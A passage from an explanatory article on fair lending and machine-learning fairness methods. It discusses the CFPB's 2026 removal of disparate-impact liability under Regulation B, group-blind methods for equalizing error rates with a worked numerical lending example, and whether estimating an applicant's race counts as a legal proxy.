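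This affects training-time methods too, because they need group labels for the training data. A card issuer would usually have to infer race from names and addresses, which introduces labeling errors. A home lender collects the labels for monitoring, but even it can't be sure it may train a model on them, because neither section mentions that use.

### The 2026 changes

From 1977, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral policy disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender had a defense if the policy met a legitimate business need that no less harmful policy could reasonably meet as well. The test did not require equal error rates, but it gave lenders a reason to look for models with smaller disparities.

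The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It argued that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, and that the committee reports behind the 1977 rule could not substitute for such wording. Opponents pointed out that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted them, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them.

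The same rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as a criterion in special purpose credit programs, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. These programs are for people who would probably not get credit on a lender's usual terms. A lender could previously limit one to a particular racial group, which was the nearest thing to a lawful racial threshold because it resembled a lower threshold for that group.

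The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but courts might not accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Later that month, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

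The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule on October 29. They are challenging its changes on disparate impact, special purpose programs and the discouragement of applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If they win, the effects test could return, but the ban on considering race in ordinary credit decisions would remain.

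Home lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so they may have to reduce a racial disparity without considering race when they decide who gets a loan.

### Training with race and deciding without it

Training-time methods such as reductions seem to let the lender enforce equalized odds without using race in its decisions, because the finished model can be group-blind. Such a model gives two applicants with identical files the same score whatever their race.

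In 2018, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley named such methods "disparate learning processes" and argued that they don't avoid unequal treatment. If other features correlate with group membership, the model uses those features to treat the groups differently. It also treats members of the same group differently, depending on how typical of the group their files look. For the same reduction in disparity, it generally loses more accuracy than group-specific thresholds would. Lipton and colleagues supported these claims with proofs and comparisons on several real datasets, and concluded that it is better to use group membership openly than covertly.

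A small example shows all three effects. A lender has 2,000 applicants from each group, and its score sorts them into three bands. In both groups, 80% of applicants in the high band would repay, compared with 40% in the middle band and none in the low band.

| Group | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 750 | 1,000 | 250 |

The lender makes the fewest mistakes, 950, by approving only the high band. The true positive rate is then 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and the false positive rate is 0.2 in A and 0.15 in B. The file also shows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. In every band, three-quarters of A live in the north and three-quarters of B live in the south. Once the lender knows the score, the address doesn't help it predict repayment.

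If the lender could use race, it would achieve equalized odds by refusing a random quarter of A's high band. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and the lender would make 150 more mistakes than before.

A group-blind lender has to use the address instead. Its best option is to refuse four in nine of the high-band applicants who live in the north, which adds 250 mistakes. The true positive rate falls to 0.53 in both groups and the false positive rate to 0.13. The lender turns away about 333 people in A and 83 in B whom it would have approved on their scores. The 83 in B are refused because most of their neighbors belong to A, and nobody in B would have lost a loan if the lender had used race.

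*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a similar example from graduate admissions, in which a model must admit men and women at equal rates without seeing anyone's sex. It does so by favoring applicants to subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This leaves a woman who applies to work on machine learning worse off. The paper warns that the resulting incentives could amplify the injustice the method is supposed to reduce. This example concerns demographic parity, but the lending example shows that equalized odds can produce the same effect.

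The argument does not apply to every dataset. In Woodworth and colleagues' clean-record example, the best rule that satisfies equalized odds uses only the payment record, so a group-blind lender loses nothing.

### Adjusting a finished score without the group

Post-processing can be group-blind as well if it estimates group membership from the applicant's other features, as Xian and Zhao's method does. Zhang and colleagues proved that the most accurate group-blind classifier under a fairness constraint can always take this form. For a yes-or-no decision, their rule is to approve an applicant if

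sum over g of w(g, 1) × Pr(G = g, Y = 1 | file) > sum over g of w(g, 0) × Pr(G = g, Y = 0 | file)

With two groups, the lender needs four probabilities for each applicant: that the person is in A and would repay, is in A and would default, is in B and would repay, and is in B and would default. If every weight w is 1, the rule approves anyone more likely to repay than to default. Changing the weights makes some kinds of mistake count for more than others.

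The lender would proceed as follows:

1. Use past applicants with known groups and outcomes to train models that estimate the four probabilities from the file.
2. Find the weights that give the best accuracy within the permitted gap, which is a convex optimization problem.
3. Estimate the four probabilities for each new applicant and apply the rule. Nobody needs to ask for the applicant's race.

Suppose the lender in the example wants only equal opportunity. The right weights are 1.7 for repayers in B, 0.3 for repayers in A and 1 for all defaulters. In the south, 86% of the middle band belong to B, so repayers there have an average weight of 1.5. Applicants with a 40% chance of repaying are therefore exactly on the borderline, and the lender approves 80% of them by lottery. In the north, only 40% of the middle band belong to B, which gives repayers an average weight of 0.86. Applicants there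 need a 54% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses the whole band.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a smoother version, which adds a reward for randomness to the objective. It replaces the sharp cut-off with a probability of approval that rises gradually around the borderline. This makes the weights easier to compute, but more people's outcomes depend partly on chance. A setting controls how wide this borderline range is.

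Tifrea and colleagues' 2024 method, FRAPPÉ, trains a second model that takes the applicant's file as input and adds a correction to the original score. The training objective penalizes both unfairness and large departures from the original scores. The lender needs group labels to train the correction, but applying it requires neither those labels nor an explicit estimate of group membership.

These methods need more information about each applicant than ordinary thresholds do. A lender that buys its scores and never sees the underlying features cannot estimate group membership. A lender that has the features can be group-blind whether it enforces the constraint during or after training. It can also use group membership at either stage, if the law allows.

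### The cost of not using race

The number of extra mistakes depends on how well the rest of the file predicts group membership. The table shows how many the lender in the example would make, on top of the original 950, under the best rule for each criterion.

| Information the lender uses | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Score and race | 100 | 150 |
| Score and address | 140 | 250 |
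| Score alone | 300 | 1,050 |

Using the score alone, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, whatever their score. A score with more than three bands would give the lender more options. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender can approve the whole middle band in both groups, which brings both true positive rates to 1 but adds 300 mistakes.

If the city were completely segregated, the address would be as useful as race, and a group-blind lender would lose nothing. But it would make the same decisions as a lender that used race openly. The better the address predicts race, the less the lender loses by being group-blind, and the less group-blindness changes its decisions.

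The large comparisons provide little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses on real data when it can't use group membership. Cruz and Hardt compared every method with thresholds that use group membership, while Xian and Zhao withheld it from every method. Measuring the loss would require post-processing the same base model twice, once with group membership and once without, and comparing accuracy at the same gap. The race-blind policy in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study can't be used to measure the loss because it didn't have to satisfy a fairness constraint.

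An adjustment based on poor estimates of group membership can also leave a gap. A lender could measure the remaining gap using applicants whose race it knows, but a card issuer may have very few such applicants.

### Whether an estimate of race is a proxy

It is uncertain whether a US lender could legally use any of these group-blind methods to equalize error rates by race. The official commentary in § 1002.6 now permits neutral criteria unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A post-processing method that estimates each applicant's race and adjusts the decision accordingly looks very much like such a proxy. A lender could reply that it wants equal error rates, not an advantage for anyone, but in the lending example it equalizes them by deliberately refusing people in a part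 of the city where most residents belong to group A.

A training-time method is less conspicuous because the finished model contains no separate estimate of race. This difference may be only formal, since the training-time and post-processing methods of Zhang and colleagues approach the same optimum with enough data. If both methods refuse the same people for the same reason, it would be odd for the law to allow one and forbid the other. Still, a court might find it harder to establish what the lender intended if the lender used the training-time method.

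The CFPB's reasons for the 2026 rule suggest that it would be suspicious of both. It worried that disparate-impact liability leads some lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies, which it called contrary to ECOA's purposes. Training a model with racial labels seems to fit that description. The CFPB also argued that this liability can push lenders to deliberately balance outcomes by race, and that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids this.

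Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because applicants aren't competing for a fixed number of places, so a lender can help one group without disadvantaging another. This is true of the equal opportunity rule in the example, which only adds approvals, but equalized odds requires the lender to refuse people it would otherwise have approved.

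Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still infer applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. This leaves lenders unsure whether they may even measure a gap in error rates, which they would have to do before using any of these methods.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses the data problem more directly by allowing providers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This gives a European lender a clearer legal basis for obtaining the labels these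 methods need, but anti-discrimination law separately determines whether the lender may set a different threshold for each ethnic group.
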